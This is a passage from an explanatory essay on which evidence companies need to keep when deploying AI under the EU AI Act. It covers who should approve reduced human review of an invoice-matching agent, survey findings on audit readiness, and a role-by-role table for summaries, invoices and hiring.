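Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, reports that companies often assume the vendor's documents will cover their own duties. Sharma assessed whether about a dozen organizations could produce, within about a week, a record of how they used each high-risk system. Usually they could not. They commonly lacked an inventory, a written reason for each system's risk classification, named human overseers, proof that someone monitored the system and could retrieve its logs, and a plan for incidents. The sample is small, and Sharma runs a company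 that does such work. But the argument doesn't depend on the numbers, because a vendor cannot know whether a customer's clerk opened a given invoice.

### Who should approve less review

A manager who will answer for the losses should decide whether to check less, because the decision means weighing the clerk's hours against a few wrong entries. For the invoices, that manager is the financial controller. Because the controller may also want the savings, the proposal should include a written opinion from the independent analyst. The controller could overrule the analyst but would have to record the reason, which the chief financial officer would see.

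Under this arrangement, the analyst in the opening example would find all 12 errors in the locked record, ask the buyers about the three spelling differences, and report that the samples had failed. The controller might still approve the reduction, because the acceptable error rate was a judgment, but would have to do so openly, with the 12 errors on the record.

Restoring review should be easier than reducing it, because an unjustified reduction may go unnoticed for months, while an unnecessary stop only adds some hours of checking. The clerk, the manager and the analyst should each be able to stop automatic posting on their own, but only the controller should be able to approve a reduction. Similarly, the AI Act requires a company to suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk,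 even if no harm has yet occurred.

The controller also needs to decide at the right time. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates", which for the invoice agent would be the launch, each important change and each reduction in checking. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows for urgent use of a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Similarly, the company could launch the invoice agent early and have the clerk check every match until the analyst finishes the tests.

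The board does not need to see prompts or individual corrections. Morrison Foerster lists more suitable material for internal reports, including the important AI uses and their owners, significant changes, control exceptions, incidents and the results of assurance work. If a report shows that the controller overruled the analyst four times in a year, a director can ask why.

### How many companies could show the evidence

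Many executives doubt that their companies could produce such evidence quickly. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 950 US business leaders conducted between February 23 and March 18. According to the firm's press release, 78% were less than fully confident of passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That figure presumably includes people who were fairly confident, so it doesn't mean that most leaders expected to fail. Such an audit also has no single accepted standard, and the respondents may have imagined very different examinations.

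Only 7% of respondents at companies still running AI pilots were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 74% at companies that had fully integrated AI. Nobody audited the companies, so the survey doesn't support Grant Thornton's conclusion that the second group is ten times more likely to pass. Better records may have allowed some companies to expand their use of AI, but executives committed to AI may also be more inclined to believe that it is under control.

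The answers about boards and plans are more concrete. About three-quarters of boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had not set expectations for AI governance. Only 20% of respondents said their organization had a tested plan for responding to AI failures. Grant Thornton sells advice on these subjects, which is a reason for some caution, but a leader is less likely to be wrong about whether a tested plan exists than about the result of a hypothetical audit.

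Concern also varied with the respondent's job. Among chief operating officers, 54% worried about regulatory uncertainty over AI agents, compared with 20% of chief information and technology officers. A company that lets its technology department both hold and interpret the evidence may therefore hear less about some risks.

Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) reports that only 18% of bank executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. The survey included only 50 people from banks, so the figure represents about nine of them and is weak evidence of low confidence in the industry with the longest experience of validating models.

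### Who holds what for three uses

The table covers one company's low-stakes meeting summaries, its invoice agent, and a high-stakes system that ranks job applicants for its Dublin office. It applies the OCC's idea of matching controls to the possible harm. "Rule" means a law requires the entry, and "judgment" means the company could reasonably choose differently. The EU rules in the hiring rows apply from December 2, 2027.

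| Use | Role | Evidence held | Moment of decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Employee who circulates the summary | The summary and any notes | Before sending it | Judgment |
| Summaries | Team manager | The inventory entry | When first allowing the tool | Judgment |
| Invoices | Clerk | Corrections and the reasons for them | At each match in the queue | Judgment |
| Invoices | Accounts payable manager | Sample results and exceptions | After a bad sample, to stop automatic posting | Judgment |
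| Invoices | IT records staff | Locked logs and copies of the results | None, because they only keep the record | Judgment |
| Invoices | Independent analyst | Test results and a written opinion | Advises before a launch, change or reduction | Judgment |
| Invoices | Financial controller | The signed decision and its reasons | Before each reduction in review | Judgment |
| Invoices | Chief financial officer | Management's tests of financial controls | At the yearly assessment | Rule, at US public companies |
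| Hiring | Trained recruiter | Reasons for following or overriding the ranking | Before the company rejects anyone | Rule for having a competent overseer, judgment for checking every rejection |
| Hiring | IT records staff | The system's automatic logs | When the retention period ends | Rule, for at least six months |
| Hiring | Independent validators | Tests for errors and bias | Advise before launch and after each change | Judgment |
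| Hiring | Head of human resources | The launch decision and incident reports | At launch, and when a risk appears | Judgment for the launch, rule for suspending use |

Internal auditors would keep copies of whatever they tested in any of these uses and report to the board, as expected under their professional standards, but they would not approve anything.

Most of the entries in this table are judgments. The laws behind it require a competent overseer, a minimum retention period for some logs and a yearly assessment of financial controls, but they let companies decide who may approve less checking. The summaries need almost no evidence because a bad one causes only a few minutes of confusion. The hiring system needs more evidence than the invoice agent because a supplier's second bill can reveal an invoice mistake, while an applicant wrongly ranked last may never find out.

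### A firm without three lines

Emett recommends a governance structure that suits the organization's size. A firm with 12 employees can't fill each of these roles separately, but three people can cover the four jobs reasonably well. Suppose the firm receives 200 invoices a month and has an owner, a bookkeeper and an outside accountant. The bookkeeper checks the matches and records the corrections. Each month, the software sends its logs to a folder that the owner controls and the bookkeeper can read but not change. Every quarter, the accountant repeats 30 of the checks, which takes an hour and a half, and the owner then decides whether to change anything. If the accountant also sold the firm the agent, the owner should ask someone else to repeat the checks.

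Many small firms would do better to keep checking everything. A firm with 200 invoices a month can check them all in ten hours. The larger company's validation took 80 hours, and a proportionate reduction in checking would save the small firm only about seven hours a month. The firm would need nearly a year to recover the time spent on validation, and the vendor might well have replaced the model by then.

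Article 26 contains no exception for size, so even a small firm would have to keep logs if it used a high-risk system to rank job applicants in the EU. Sharma advises teams with few resources to first list their AI systems, then write down why each one is or is not high-risk, then name overseers for the riskiest, and finally test whether the monitoring, logs and incident reporting work. The owner can test the logs in an afternoon by asking the vendor for the complete record of one decision from three months ago.
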